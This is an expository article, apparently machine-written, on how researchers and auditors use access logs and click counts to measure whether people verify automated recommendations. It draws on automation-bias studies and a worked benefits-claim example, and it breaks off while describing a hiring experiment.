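# Measuring how people check automated recommendations through clicks and access logs

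## What access logs record and what they are taken to show

Decision-support software recommends an action to a person, who then decides. Much of this software keeps the supporting information behind panels, tabs or links and logs each time the user opens one. Researchers count these log entries to study how people check automated advice. Auditors and managers use them as evidence that a person reviewed a case before the organisation acted on it.

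Suppose a reviewer in a benefits office handles claims for housing support. For each claim, the screen shows an automated system's recommendation above eight closed panels: identity, household, earnings, savings, rent, medical evidence, earlier claims and correspondence. On one claim, the system recommends refusal because the claimant earns too much. The recommendation is wrong, because the earnings panel contains an employer's letter showing that the job ended last month. The reviewer opens the household panel, then the earnings panel, and forty seconds later clicks "refuse". The log records the two openings and the decision, each with a time, but not whether the reviewer read the letter.

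### The terms, applied to one claim

Each click on a closed panel is an *information request*, a logged user action that opens information not already visible. Reading the claimant's name at the top of the screen doesn't count because the name was already visible. The *access count* is the number of information requests in a defined period, usually between the recommendation and the decision, and is two for this claim.

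*Verification* means comparing a recommendation with independent information before accepting or rejecting it. The reviewer would verify the refusal by comparing the employer's letter with the system's income figure. Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Bias through Verifiability*, discuss public decisions such as the distribution of child benefits, and they use "verification behavior" broadly, for any checking of whether a system's output is correct. They also describe expressing how hard a system is to check as the number of steps a user needs to acquire, transform, interpret and use the information. On the benefits screen, a click completes a step of acquiring information. Turning weekly pay into a monthly figure and comparing it with the income limit are further steps, which logs don't record because the reviewer does them mentally or on scrap paper.

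*Reliance* is acting on a recommendation. It is *over-reliance* when the recommendation is wrong, as with this refusal. If the system had correctly recommended an award and the reviewer had refused anyway, that would have been *under-reliance*. This refusal is also a *commission error*, an error made by following a wrong automated recommendation or alert. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the rent panel shows a figure two years out of date, no warning appears, and the reviewer approves the wrong amount.

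Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, use a common definition of *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. *Distrust* is the attitude that the system may mislead or do harm. Both differ from reliance. A reviewer who distrusts the system may still accept its refusals because forty claims are waiting. Some researchers also think that trust and distrust can coexist, so the reviewer might trust the system's arithmetic but distrust its employment records, although a widely used questionnaire places the two at opposite ends of one scale.

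*Vigilance* is sustained, attentive readiness to notice that something is wrong. A vigilant reviewer still notices an odd figure late in the afternoon. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less than a stated standard requires. If the office requires reviewers to open both earnings and savings before refusing a claim on financial grounds, a reviewer who opens only household and earnings falls short of the standard, even if the refusal is correct. *Automation bias* is using an automated cue instead of attentively seeking and processing information. For example, a reviewer sees "refuse: income too high", treats it as a finding, and looks no further.

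### Where the measure came from

That definition of automation bias comes from aviation research. For *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights that contained opportunities for omission and commission errors. They attributed such errors to automated cues serving as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. If the errors happen because people did not seek information, it is natural to count how often they seek it.

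The early experiments mostly could not count how often people checked automated recommendations. Linda Skitka, a psychologist who worked with Kathleen Mosier on the problem for NASA, gave 80 students a simplified flying task with a moving target to track, a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka reports in *Automation* that the aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges and map were always right and the aid was not. The aid still helped overall, raising correct responses from 83.68 to 88.67 out of 100.

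Skitka concluded that people were less vigilant when they had the aid. The missed events support that, but they don't show whether students looked at the gauges, which were always in plain view. A student who followed a wrong directive might never have looked at the gauge, or might have seen it and believed the aid instead. Skitka recognised this difficulty and designed later studies to avoid it, using written scenarios that presented the automated and ordinary readings with equal prominence.

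A second experiment in her report has the same ambiguity. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive did not reduce commission errors, and neither did telling people that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand lowered commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training. Because every gauge was always visible, there was no way to tell whether people didn't look at the gauges when prompted to verify, or looked and still made the errors. Hiding each reading until someone takes a recorded action to see it can partly answer this question. Later researchers did this in the AutoCAMS experiments, which used a simulated life-support system.

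Researchers typically treated complacency separately from automation bias until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the two together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Experts show it as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. They argued that automation bias depends on similar processes of attention, and they treated the two as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This fits Skitka's result if "prevent" means "eliminate" rather than "reduce", because her best-trained group still followed over 40 per cent of the wrong directives.

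If attention is central to both problems, as the 2010 review suggests, then a record of what people attended to is relevant to both. A log of opened panels looks like such a record, but it is only indirect evidence of attention because it records clicks.

Policy writers often define automation bias more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and does not mention seeking information. The definition affects what researchers can prove from a log. A reviewer who opens all eight panels, reads them carefully and still accepts the wrong refusal has over-relied on the system, but it is much less clear that this reviewer replaced information seeking with a shortcut.

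### From a click to a conclusion

An access log records that a reviewer opened the earnings panel. Concluding from this that the reviewer was vigilant or distrusted the system takes several inferences, and any one of them can be wrong even if the others are right.

The log records only that the panel was opened, but a missing entry still supports a fairly strong conclusion. If the employer's letter appears only in the earnings panel, and the reviewer neither opened that panel nor heard about the job from elsewhere, the letter played no part in the decision.

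An access log records that a panel was opened, which doesn't establish that the reviewer looked at it. People open panels by accident or open all eight in a row out of habit, and phone calls interrupt them. The log entry is the same whether the reviewer is careful or absent-minded.

An access log can show that a reviewer opened a document, but not that the reviewer understood it. Someone can look over a letter and fail to register that it says a job has ended. This is called *looking without seeing*: opening information that contradicts a recommendation without taking it in. Hondrich and Ruschemeier list it among the attention problems that researchers have found behind automation bias, along with incomplete cross-checking and actively discounting contradictory information. Of these three, only incomplete cross-checking leaves an obvious gap in an access log.

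An access log cannot show whether the information entered into the decision. One reviewer may understand that the job has ended but discount this and refuse anyway, assuming that the system has newer data. Another may decide to refuse first and open the panel afterwards, to copy the income figure into the decision letter. In both cases the log would show the request before the decision, because it can record only the time of the final click, not when the reviewer made up their mind.

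**An attitude to the system prompted the request.** This inference goes from the click back to its cause. The reviewer may have opened the letter because they suspected the income figure, because office rules require it, because the claim is unusual, or because they are new and open everything. Even proof that they read the letter, understood it and acted on it would not show why they opened it.

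### Why researchers and auditors count anyway

Access logs are appealing partly because the software produces them as a by-product and nobody has to interrupt the reviewer. Questionnaires give a reading only when someone asks, and *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 paper on measuring trust, adds that they are invasive and that their presentation can bias the answers. A reviewer whose manager asks "do you check the evidence?" knows which answer is expected. Log entries are also timestamped, so they show whether a panel opened before or after the recommendation appeared.

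Access logs are also attractive because the usual measures leave a gap. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for experiments that measured *appropriate reliance*, meaning that people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice, and kept 22 studies from 729 search results. Sixteen reported the accuracy of decisions, thirteen reported over-reliance and eight under-reliance, and many added ratings of trust or confidence. The studies had limited agreement on what to measure and followed three different views of appropriate reliance, which can differ widely, as in the benefits claim.

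Suppose the reviewer gives a provisional judgement before seeing the recommendation, as participants did in most of the 22 studies. The reviewer leans towards refusal, sees the wrong recommendation to refuse, and refuses. On what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, this is over-reliance, because the final decision matches wrong advice. The appropriateness view excludes the case because the advice did not change the reviewer's judgement. This view measures how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their judgement despite wrong advice. The dominance view, which concerns the technology's influence for good or ill, classes the case as "detrimental reliance". If the reviewer had leaned towards an award and then switched to refusal, the decision would count as a failure on all three views.

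None of the three takes account of what the reviewer looked at, so a person who read every panel and a person who read none receive the same label if their judgements match. The measures listed in the review are all decisions or ratings, and none counts information requests. Raees and Papangelis complain that studies of methods for getting people to engage with AI advice "barely measure how users engage" with them. An access log provides at least some evidence of what people do between seeing the advice and acting on it.

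Access counts can also be used where nobody knows the right answer. Experimenters can score over-reliance because they planted the wrong recommendations. A benefits office may learn that a refusal was wrong only if the claimant appeals, but it can get the access count the same day. That is convenient for an office that has to show that its human review is real. In the European Union, data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, argue that human oversight requires someone to actively assess and verify a recommendation rather than passively approve it.

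### Two readings of a high count

A reviewer who opens six of eight panels before deciding could be read as vigilant. Kupfer and colleagues took this approach in a hiring experiment in which participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. They treated higher scores on "verification intensity" as less automation bias, and found that higher scores were associated with better choices of applicant. Participants warned about system errors scored higher. On this reading, a manager would want reviewers to open more panels.

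The other reading is that the reviewer distrusts the system. Kohn and colleagues list verification as a behavioural measure of trust, along with reliance, delegation and decision time. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, explains that people who trust a system follow it more readily and oversee it less. Opening six panels would then point to a problem with the system or its reputation, and a manager might want the number to fall.

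The framework that Kohn and colleagues use weakens the case for reading checks as distrust. Their model of trust has six components, only one of which is trust itself. They class verification as risk-taking, which depends on how a person's trust weighs against the risk they perceive. A reviewer could therefore trust the system equally on two claims but open one panel for a small adjustment to a payment and six for a refusal that might leave a family without its home.

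The two readings lead to different predictions. If requests show vigilance, people who make more of them should catch more wrong recommendations. If requests show distrust, people who rate the system as less trustworthy should make more of them, and a person should make more after seeing the system fail. Both readings could be true of the same reviewer, such as one who caught a wrong income figure last week and has been warier and more watchful since. An access log doesn't record which recommendations were wrong or what the reviewer thought of the system, and a researcher needs to know both to tell the two readings apart.

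## Setting up the interface and the log

Closed panels like those on the benefits screen let researchers count checks, but opening each one takes a pointer movement, a click and a short wait. This may make people check less, or in a different order. For example, a reviewer who would have glanced at all eight items on an open page may open only two panels.

### Envelopes and boxes

Psychologists who study decision making have worked with this trade-off since the 1970s. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard (2011), in *The role of process data*, trace the method to John Payne's work in 1976. On an *information board*, each piece of information is on a card in its own envelope. Someone choosing a flat might open one envelope for its rent and another for its size, while the experimenter notes which envelopes they open and in what order. *Mouselab*, which Payne developed with James Bettman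 and Eric Johnson, moved the board to a computer screen and also recorded the time spent on each item.

A later version, MouselabWEB, runs in an ordinary web browser. The MouselabWEB paper, *Monitoring information acquisition processes on the Web*, reports that each box shows its contents only while the pointer is over it, and that the program records when each box opens and closes.

Researchers still use it. In *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues (2026) analysed how 1,451 Americans chose between options with different cash bonuses and real carbon emissions. Democrats spent relatively more of their viewing time on the emissions boxes than Republicans did. Every trial began with a click at the centre of the grid, which put all the boxes at the same distance from the pointer, and the researchers randomised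 whether bonuses or emissions appeared on top. Position matters because people tend to start with the upper left box, which then gets more attention, according to MouselabWEB's list of common questions. If the identity panel is in that corner of the benefits screen, people may open it often only because of its position.

### What the extra effort changes

In 1996, Lohse and Johnson compared Mouselab with an eye tracker, a device that records where a person looks. People chose between apartments and between gambles. Ten measures differed significantly between the two methods, including the choices people made. Those using Mouselab took longer to acquire information and searched more systematically. A 2012 study, *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, used an eye tracker for a question that others had studied with Mouselab, because the effort of moving a pointer can alter how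 people process what they find.

The delay is sometimes large enough to require a redesign. For the 2025 study *Attention Allocation for Dysphoric Information in Adults with Depression Symptoms*, researchers doubled the viewing time to 20 seconds per trial after a pilot showed that going through a set of images with the mouse took longer than looking over them. *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search* examines a simpler task, finding a target on a display. People did worse when they could see the display only through a small moving window, and worse still when they moved the window with the mouse instead of their gaze.

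A more damaging criticism is that Mouselab itself may have led people to use simple rules. Many experiments had found that people in a hurry use such rules, for example deciding on one feature and ignoring the rest, rather than weighing everything together. Researchers usually attributed this to limited mental capacity. Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Multiple-Reason Decision Making Based on Automatic Processing*, suspected that hiding the information in boxes was the cause. They showed people all the information openly in one experiment and used standard Mouselab under different time limits in another. When nothing restricted the search, people could combine all the information, weighted by importance, extremely quickly. A third experiment with more complex decisions gave the same result. If they are right, a hurried benefits reviewer who opens only the earnings panel may be adapting to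 slow panels, and might have weighed all eight items if the page had shown them together.

Defenders of the method reply that choices alone are also ambiguous, since one choice can fit several theories of how the person made it. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues recommend stating in advance what a theory predicts about the search, and combining methods so that one makes up for another's weaknesses. Their example is the priority heuristic, a proposed rule for choosing between gambles by comparing one feature at a time. It implies that people look at a gamble's minimum outcome more often and for longer than at its maximum. Data from a test with MouselabWEB were largely inconsistent with the rule's predictions.

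This reply works well for comparisons within one screen. The minimum and the maximum take the same effort to open, so effort alone can't explain why people prefer one to the other. It works less well for totals. If reviewers open an average of two panels per claim when the panels start closed, that doesn't show how much they would look at if everything were visible. A comparison between busy and quiet days could also have the problem that Glöckner and Betsch found.

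Labels on the panels can also influence what reviewers look for. In a method called active information search, people receive a bare description of a problem and must ask for anything else they want to know. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues report that people often don't ask about probabilities, which traditional experiments with gambles give them. Similarly, a panel labelled "savings" reminds the reviewer that savings might matter.

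### Deciding what counts as a request

If the panels open on hover, as in MouselabWEB, a reviewer moving the pointer from household to rent may cross earnings and open it for a fifth of a second, which adds an unintended request to the log. MouselabWEB's data tool deletes openings shorter than a threshold that the researcher sets in milliseconds. Raising the threshold removes more accidental openings but also removes real checks, since a reviewer needs only a moment to see that the savings figure is zero. Requiring a click prevents most accidental openings but takes more effort from the reviewer.

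The software may also write more than one line for each opening. For example, LogUI, a tool for recording what people do on web pages, records one event when the pointer enters an item and another when it leaves, as described in its *Event Handlers (Hovering)*. An analyst who counts both lines will report twice as many openings as there were.

How long an item stays open affects both the number of requests and the view time. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (2013) used a form of Mouselab in which a box opened with a click and closed when the person released the mouse button. Panels that stay open until the end of the claim produce fewer requests, because the reviewer can look back at earnings without clicking again. They also make view times misleading, because the earnings panel is still open while the reviewer reads about rent. Two offices with equally careful reviewers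 could therefore report quite different numbers if their panels close at different times.

There is no single correct way to count repeat openings. A reviewer may reopen the earnings panel to compare the figure with the rent, or because a phone call made them forget it. Counting every opening measures activity, while counting each panel once measures how much of the file the reviewer opened. The full count can overstate checking by a forgetful reviewer and understate it for one who remembers the earnings figure and compares it with the rent without reopening the panel.

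Some screens load with a panel already open. If the software logs this as the user opening the panel, even a reviewer who checks nothing will be recorded as making one request per claim. The log should still record that the panel was displayed, or an auditor may conclude that the reviewer could not have seen its contents.

The counting window needs a start and an end. If the recommendation appears after the claim loads, starting the window at loading counts ordinary reading of the file as checks on the recommendation. Starting too late misses the first checks. A window that runs past the decision also counts panels that the reviewer opened to copy figures into the letter. If the software lets reviewers change their minds after clicking "refuse", ending the window at the first such click misses any checking that led to the change.

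Idle time mostly distorts view time. A reviewer who goes to lunch with the earnings panel open appears to have studied it for an hour. Idle time can also inflate the count of panel openings if the software logs the reviewer out and automatically reopens the same panels on return. The software can stop timing after a set period without input, but a reviewer may read a long medical report for several minutes without touching the mouse, and a short limit would leave out some of that reading time.

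People also check outside the interface. The reviewer might phone the employer, look at a paper file or ask a colleague who handled the previous claim. The log doesn't record these checks, so the count understates checking, probably most for experienced staff who know where else to look. An experimenter can remove other sources from the room, while an office can ask reviewers to note outside checks, though they may forget.

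Lost records can mislead an analyst because they look like inaction. If the network drops while a reviewer opens four panels, the log contains only the decision, and the reviewer seems to have decided the claim without reading it. If the events that record panels closing are lost, the measured viewing times are too long. Software that resends a record after a failure may store it twice and inflate the count. Numbering events in sequence exposes both gaps and duplicates, and recording when each session starts and ends lets an analyst distinguish a reviewer who opened nothing from a logger that had stopped working.

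### Simulator, reference viewer or browser

Researchers have logged checking in three main kinds of set-up, each of which leaves different gaps in the record. In a simulator such as AutoCAMS, the experimenters control everything the person can consult, so outside sources are hardly a problem. Readings disappear after ten seconds, so anyone who wants to watch a gauge for half a minute has to request it three times. The number of requests therefore reflects continued monitoring as well as first looks. This is useful in process control but would be unnatural for reading a document such as an employer's letter.

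Using a reference viewer inside the application is closer to office work. In one experiment, for example, the prescribing software included a viewer for drug information. The log can record which reference someone opened while handling each case, but not which sentences they read, what they already knew, or what they looked up on a phone.

A browser extension, a small program added to a web browser, can record the pages people visit across different websites, and researchers have used one this way with chatbot users. It records visits to sources the designer didn't anticipate, but someone then has to decide which visits were related to the recommendation, because a person might open a news site to check it or to take a break.

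SearchLog (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is a current tool of this kind, built for laboratory studies of people searching the open web. The researcher starts and stops each session, and the extension records clicks, scrolling, typed words, the text under the pointer, search queries, the ranking of results and changes of tab. A server program on the same machine saves the events in order as they happen, which reduces the risk of losing them. In the sample log, one line records a person typing "how solar panels work" and another records the resulting Google search 0.9 seconds later. One search therefore takes up two lines, so the analyst still needs a rule for what to count.

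Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the results, and someone can read an answer there without clicking on anything. SearchLog also saves the text of these summaries, unlike the six earlier tools that He and colleagues compared it with. The saved text shows what was on the page, but not whether the person read it.

He and colleagues tested SearchLog by having a tester follow six scripts, which included searching in several tabs and typing after the session had ended. SearchLog recorded the expected events and stopped when it should. These demonstration tasks don't show how many records would go missing in a long study with ordinary participants. SearchLog works only in Chrome and related browsers, and supports Google and Bing. If either company rearranges its results page, the extension may fail to extract the results until somebody updates it. It therefore includes a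 dry run, a simulated session that researchers can use to find such failures before participants arrive.

### What sits behind the button

The form of the hidden evidence also matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people in the United States to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, of which 30 per cent on average were wrong. A button beside each answer opened a side panel, which showed one group the full article, another group the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the last group an explanation written by a language model.

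| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (approximate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The bottom row can be calculated from the two above it if exactly 30 per cent of answers were wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they made very different errors. People with the AI explanation accepted nearly everything, so they were right about almost all the correct answers and missed most of the wrong ones. Those with the three paragraphs caught the most wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones.

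These differences arose even though people in every group had opened the evidence. Irons and colleagues discarded a participant's data for an article if they were given the full text and never opened it, or if they were in another group and opened the evidence for fewer than four of the five answers. Because of this rule, the experiment can't show whether people open short explanations more often than long documents. But two groups with almost the same access counts, one reading paragraphs and the other explanations, differed greatly in how many errors they caught.

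The explanations in this study were unusually one-sided. The researchers prompted the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. They also told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer. A neutral or two-sided explanation might do less harm.

The full-article group also shows a problem with counting windows, because opening the article once gave access to evidence for all five answers. A count for each answer could show one request for the first and none for the other four, even if the person had checked every one. For this group, Irons and colleagues applied their rule to the whole article. A benefits office would need to do the same if one bank statement was evidence of both earnings and savings.

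### One log, two counts

On the benefits screen, suppose that opening a panel closes the previous one. The reviewer's next claim produces these lines:

```
10:14:02.0  claim loads with identity panel open
10:14:03.1  recommendation appears: refuse, savings too high
10:14:11.2  reviewer opens earnings
10:14:11.6  reviewer opens savings
10:14:48.0  reviewer opens rent
10:15:03.5  reviewer opens savings
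10:15:20.3  reviewer clicks "refuse"
10:15:31.9  reviewer opens savings
```

One analyst counts every request between the recommendation and the decision and gets four: earnings, savings, rent and savings again. Another counts the different panels the reviewer had time to read, using a one-second minimum chosen before looking at the data. This analyst gets two, savings and rent, because savings counts only once and earnings was open for only 0.4 seconds, probably because of a misplaced click.

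Both analysts leave out the identity panel, which the reviewer did not open, and the last line, which came after the decision. A program that counted every panel display would have reported six. Counts of four and two are both defensible, but an office that switched from the first rule to the second this year could appear to have halved its checking even though its reviewers worked the same way as before.

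## Turning the log into a score

Suppose the benefits system recommends refusing another claim because the claimant earns too much. The income limit rises with the size of the household, and the system has used an old record of the household. The household panel lists a baby born in March. With the baby included, the limit is higher than the claimant's pay, so the recommendation is wrong.

To check whether the claimant earns too much, a reviewer needs the earnings panel for current pay and the household panel for the limit. The earlier claims and correspondence panels are also relevant, because either might show a change in working hours, but the reviewer can do without them. The identity, savings, rent and medical evidence panels are irrelevant. Four of the eight panels are therefore relevant, and two of those four are necessary.

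Reviewer A opens every panel except household and medical evidence, once each. Reviewer B opens only earnings and household. Each takes 60 seconds to decide. A has a panel open for 36 of those seconds and B for 24.

| Score | Formula | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access count | Information requests in the counting window | 6 | 2 |
| Different items opened | Items opened at least once | 6 | 2 |
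| Relevant-information share | Relevant items opened ÷ all relevant items | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Necessary-information share | Necessary items opened ÷ all necessary items | 1/2 = 0.5 | 2/2 = 1.0 |
| Critical item | Yes if the person opened the item that exposes the error | No | Yes |
| View-time share | Time with information open ÷ task time | 36/60 = 0.60 | 24/60 = 0.40 |
| Time per opened item | Time with information open ÷ different items opened | 6 s | 12 s |

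A leads on both counts, on relevant share and on view-time share. Only B opened the panel that shows the refusal is wrong.

### Counting openings

The access count measures how active a person was in the file. Calculating it takes no knowledge of the case, so it also works when there is no particular recommendation to check. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used it this way in AutoCAMS, where an automated aid raises an alarm when it detects a fault and then suggests a diagnosis. While the alarm is silent, there is no diagnosis to compare with the readings, so the researchers counted mouse clicks per minute over the two minutes before each fault. After an alarm, they calculated the share of relevant readings that people opened.

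Some of the students had seen the aid miss two faults during training, while the rest had only heard that it might fail. In the quiet periods, the first group made 19.06 requests per minute and the second made 14.43. After an alarm, students opened about 60 per cent of the relevant readings on average, with no difference between the groups. Combining the two scores into one total for the session would have hidden that the groups differed in monitoring but not in checking diagnoses.

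Counts are hard to compare between cases of different sizes. Four requests would be thorough for a claim with four panels but not for one with forty. Dividing the number of different items opened by the number available makes the comparison easier. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims to assess, each with an AI verdict and two evidence documents that opened with a click. Overall, 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The figure was 83 per cent among people who saw only the verdict and the system's certainty, but 55 and 57 per cent in two groups that also saw a written explanation.

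This score measures how much of the available material people opened, and it treats every document as equally useful. If the first document disproves a claim, someone who stops there has missed nothing they needed, but they are not counted among the 64 per cent. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanations may often have told people enough that they needed only one document or neither. Whether skipping a document was efficient or careless depends on whether reading it would have changed the person's mind.

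### Listing what a check needs

Calculating the relevant and necessary shares requires somebody who knows the work to say what a proper check of each case would cover. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) did this for the AutoCAMS simulation with a *task analysis*, a breakdown of the steps that a job requires. Each fault has its own symptoms, so for each diagnosis they identified the readings that could help someone check it and the smaller set needed to determine whether it was correct.

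The simplest faults had two necessary readings, and those of medium difficulty had three or four. For the hardest faults, two readings left two possible diagnoses, so the operator also had to make two adjustments to the life-support system to choose between them. Manzey and colleagues counted these adjustments as necessary steps. On the hardest faults, people with the most highly automated aid completed fewer of the necessary steps than the others. Most of them opened the readings but tended to leave out the adjustments, so a score based on readings alone would not have shown the difference. In a benefits office, the equivalent of these adjustments might be a phone call to an employer.

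For the benefits claim, an experienced caseworker would start from the reason for the recommendation, since checking a refusal over savings requires different panels from checking one over earnings. The caseworker would list the ways "earns too much" could be wrong, such as an out-of-date wage or the wrong household size, and find where each mistake would show. Every panel that could help is classed as relevant, and the smallest set that would rule out all the mistakes is classed as necessary. It is safer to do this before anyone has seen the logs, because afterwards it is tempting to class panels as necessary just because the best reviewers opened them.

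Relevant-information share divides the number of relevant items a person opened by the number the experts listed. It is easily confused with the proportion of opened items that were relevant, which divides by the number of items the person opened. That proportion measures how selective the person was, and it is 3/6 for A and 2/2 for B. The two shares used here take no account of wasted openings, so someone who opens all eight panels out of habit scores 1.0 on both.

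Relevant share rises when people check more of the relevant items, so it can fall because they have become careless or because they have learned which items they can skip. In AutoCAMS it fell over time while necessary share held steady, which fits learning better than carelessness. Necessary share is closer to what most auditors want to know, but it depends more on the list being right.

Suppose a second caseworker insists that correspondence is also necessary, because claimants often write in about changes before anyone updates the file. Of the three panels now necessary, A opened earnings and correspondence, and B opened earnings and household. Both score 0.67, so B's lead disappears even though neither reviewer did anything different. An analyst can have the experts make their lists separately, record where they disagree, and calculate the score under each list. If B leads on one list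 and ties on the other, the analyst can't tell from the log which reviewer checked better, because the experts disagree about which panels are necessary for this claim.

A single list also works badly when reviewers can find the same information in more than one panel. If the correspondence panel contains a recent payslip, a reviewer could get the current pay there without opening the earnings panel. Opening correspondence and household would then be a complete check, but the original list would give it 0.5. The fix is to list each sufficient combination (earnings and household, or correspondence and household), score the reviewer against each, and keep the highest score. A would still get 0.5, since both combinations include the household panel.

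Refuting a recommendation can also take less evidence than confirming it. On the claim from the first benefits example, the employer's letter showed that the job had ended. If the claimant had no other income, the letter alone was enough to reject the recommended refusal. A careful reviewer who stopped there would score 0.5 on a list that included the household panel, whereas confirming a correct refusal would require both panels. The experts should therefore mark any item that contradicts the recommendation outright, and the analyst should treat the check as complete once the reviewer has opened such an item. Prior knowledge is harder to allow for; for example, a reviewer who dealt with the same family last week may already know about the baby.

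Averages can also hide how many claims were fully checked. If 100 claims have two necessary panels each, a mean share of 0.9 could mean that reviewers opened only one of the two panels on 20 claims, or that they opened neither on 10. Half a check may tell a reviewer very little, since knowing the pay without the limit doesn't show whether someone earns too much. It is therefore useful to give the proportion of claims with a complete check beside the mean. That proportion is 80 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second.

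### One decisive item

When the analyst knows exactly where the error is, a yes-or-no score may be enough. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), 120 medical students prescribed for fictional patients in a simulated prescribing system. Each scenario involved prescribing three or eight medicines, one of which was unsafe for that patient. The students could open a reference page for any medicine. To look for missed errors, the researchers recorded whether each student had opened the page for the unsafe medicine. When the system had raised a false alarm about a safe medicine, they also recorded whether the student had opened its page. A student who looked up seven safe medicines but not the unsafe one would get a "no", despite a high access count.

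The score is useful only if opening a reference page can help someone spot the error. A pharmacist and one of the researchers therefore checked that the pages gave clear and sufficient information to identify the errors. In ordinary office work, this score can be calculated only after an appeal or audit has found the error.

A looser measure is whether the person opened anything at all. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used it with 308 American adults who answered difficult factual questions with the help of an AI system. In four of the tasks, the AI's answer came with three links to sources. People clicked on at least one link about 26 per cent of the time, but most either never clicked (189 people) or clicked in all four tasks (45).

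Answers were right 60.1 per cent of the time when people had clicked and 49.2 per cent when they had not. People who clicked also took about twice as long, 2.11 minutes against 1.08. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from differences between those who did and those who did not. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37 per cent of the time. An "any source" score does not show whether they had found a page with the answer on it, whereas the prescribing score at least shows that the student opened the right page.

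### What the seconds add

Time scores are meant to capture what people do after opening something. A simple one is the total time from the alert to the decision, which Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, call verification time. It includes reading, thinking and anything else the person does in between. In their AutoCAMS experiment, people who had seen the aid fail at the start of the session had a higher necessary share than people who had not (they opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, against 92.0 per cent), but the groups did not differ significantly in verification time.

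View-time share is the proportion of task time during which a person has reference information open. Lyell and colleagues divided viewing time by task time because eight prescriptions take longer to enter than three and involve more references to read. Students spent 33.6 per cent of their time viewing references in the short scenarios and 19.5 per cent in the long ones, but the proportion who opened the page for the unsafe medicine did not differ significantly between the two.

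Students spent a smaller percentage of their time viewing references in the long scenarios, but their total viewing time may have risen slightly. The median scenario took 2 minutes 45 seconds with three medicines and 5 minutes 25 seconds with eight, and applying the percentages to those times gives about 55 and 63 seconds of viewing. This is only a rough estimate, because the percentages come from scenarios in which students opened at least one reference, and the medians come from all scenarios. Per medicine, the estimate is about 18 seconds in the short scenarios and 8 in the long ones. The same log can therefore be reported as slightly more reading in total or much less reading per medicine, and readers can't tell which is meant if an analyst reports only the percentage.

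Time data also go missing more easily than click data. The researchers could not calculate view-time share for 100 of the 466 scenarios in which students had opened references, mostly because the software had failed to record the task time. They still knew which pages the students had opened.

Time per opened item is meant to show whether people lingered. Manzey and colleagues found that it was longer among people who caught a wrong diagnosis than among those who followed it, although both groups had opened similar shares of the necessary readings. But people may also linger because a document is longer or they take a phone call. The score works best for comparing time spent on the same item in different circumstances. Analysts also need to state which time they divide by the number of items opened. B's score is 12 seconds per panel using view time, but 30 using the full 60 seconds before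 the decision.

### Clicks, pages and time in a hiring experiment

The hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues is probably the plainest use of raw activity as a measure of checking. In it, 93 people, mostly psychology students, played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants using a dashboard. Its first level showed all the applicants and the system's ratings. Clicking on an applicant opened a second level with their background, where participants could open detail pages on education, abilities and personality. A third level held the transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

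The researchers planted three errors in each task. The system overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only at the second level. The software recorded the time spent, the clicks and the pages visited at each level, and the researchers treated all three as indicators of "verification intensity".

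Participants received one of three sets of instructions. A control group read a basic description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A third group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. Half of the participants saw a single percentage for each applicant on the first level, and the other half saw three separate ratings.

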